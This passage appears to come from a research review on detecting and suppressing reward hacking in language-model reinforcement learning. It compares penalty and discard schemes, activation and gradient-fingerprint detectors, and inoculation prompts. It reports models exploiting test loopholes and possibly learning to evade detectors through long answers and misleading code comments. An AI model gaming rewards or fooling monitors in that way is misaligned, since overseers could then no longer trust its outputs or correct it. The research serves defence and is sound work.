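An honest wrong answer earned 0.5, less than the exploit's average of 0.8, and one of the three runs began hacking. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns 0.5 + 3s on average, so it earns more than the exploit only if s is above 10%. A penalty of 4 points would lower the exploit's average to −0.1, but it would also punish honest answers more severely when the detector flags them by mistake.

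The formula uses the share of exploits the detector catches, not its overall accuracy. This probably explains why a penalty worked with the judge, which was right only about half the time during training but caught roughly 85% to 95% of exploits. But the judge also raised many false alarms, and both uses of it left the model noticeably worse at programming than the probe did. At equal accuracy, discarding preserved about 2.3 points more programming performance than penalising.

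A policy may learn to exploit the mistakes of a detector that affects its reward, as with OpenAI's reasoning monitor. In the runs that ended in hacking, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 points over training. In one run, answers grew to over 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was often wrong. In another, the model wrote programs with more comments, some of them misleading. There were too few such runs to show that training had taught the model to evade detection.

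#### Detectors based on internal activity

Internal signals may be harder for a policy to disguise than its text. Gupta and Joshi describe a trial in which Wu and Tang identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanied shortcuts and, during training, reduced the advantage of answers that showed it. This cut Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised its accuracy on LeetCode problems from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the pattern only when the trained model wrote its answers left the hacking rate at 72.3%.

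In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculated how the model's parameters would have to change to make each answer more likely, and compressed the result into a short list of numbers, called a fingerprint. They sorted the fingerprints into two groups and had a strong language model inspect 16 examples from each to decide which group represented reward hacking.

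They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with problems whose prompts contained a disguised copy of the right answer. They stopped reinforcement learning early, sampled new answers, discarded those that looked like reward hacking, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table shows the model's true accuracy.

| Training | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| No leaked answers | 48.4% | 36.5% |
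| Leaked answers, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Then fine-tuned on randomly chosen accepted answers | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Then fine-tuned on answers chosen by fingerprint | 37.1% | 23.3% |

Most of the recovery in mathematics, from 5.7% to 30.5%, came from stopping early. The fingerprints added 6.6 points, or 5.1 more than random selection. In code, the fingerprints were essential because fine-tuning on randomly chosen answers made the model worse. Detection became less reliable once more than 90% of answers were hacks, so engineers would have to act before then. Wang and colleagues used the detector to choose data for fine-tuning, so the policy had little chance to adapt to it. A detector that scored every step of a long run might be less reliable.

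Cleaning the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning can also help. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, who fine-tuned six models on a set of examples in which only 1.2% contained hacking. Two of the models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Selecting the examples by true reward instead of proxy reward prevented this.

#### Inoculation prompts

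The LeetCode comparison also included inoculation prompting, which needs no detector. During training, the prompt states that exploiting the tests is acceptable, so that the model may learn to do it only when the prompt allows it. Engineers remove the statement when they use the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had found that this limits how far bad behaviour spreads to other situations. In the LeetCode environment, it did not reliably prevent the exploit itself. Some runs had little hacking once the researchers removed the prompt, while others had learned the exploit almost completely. The prompt that protected best also reduced programming performance the most.
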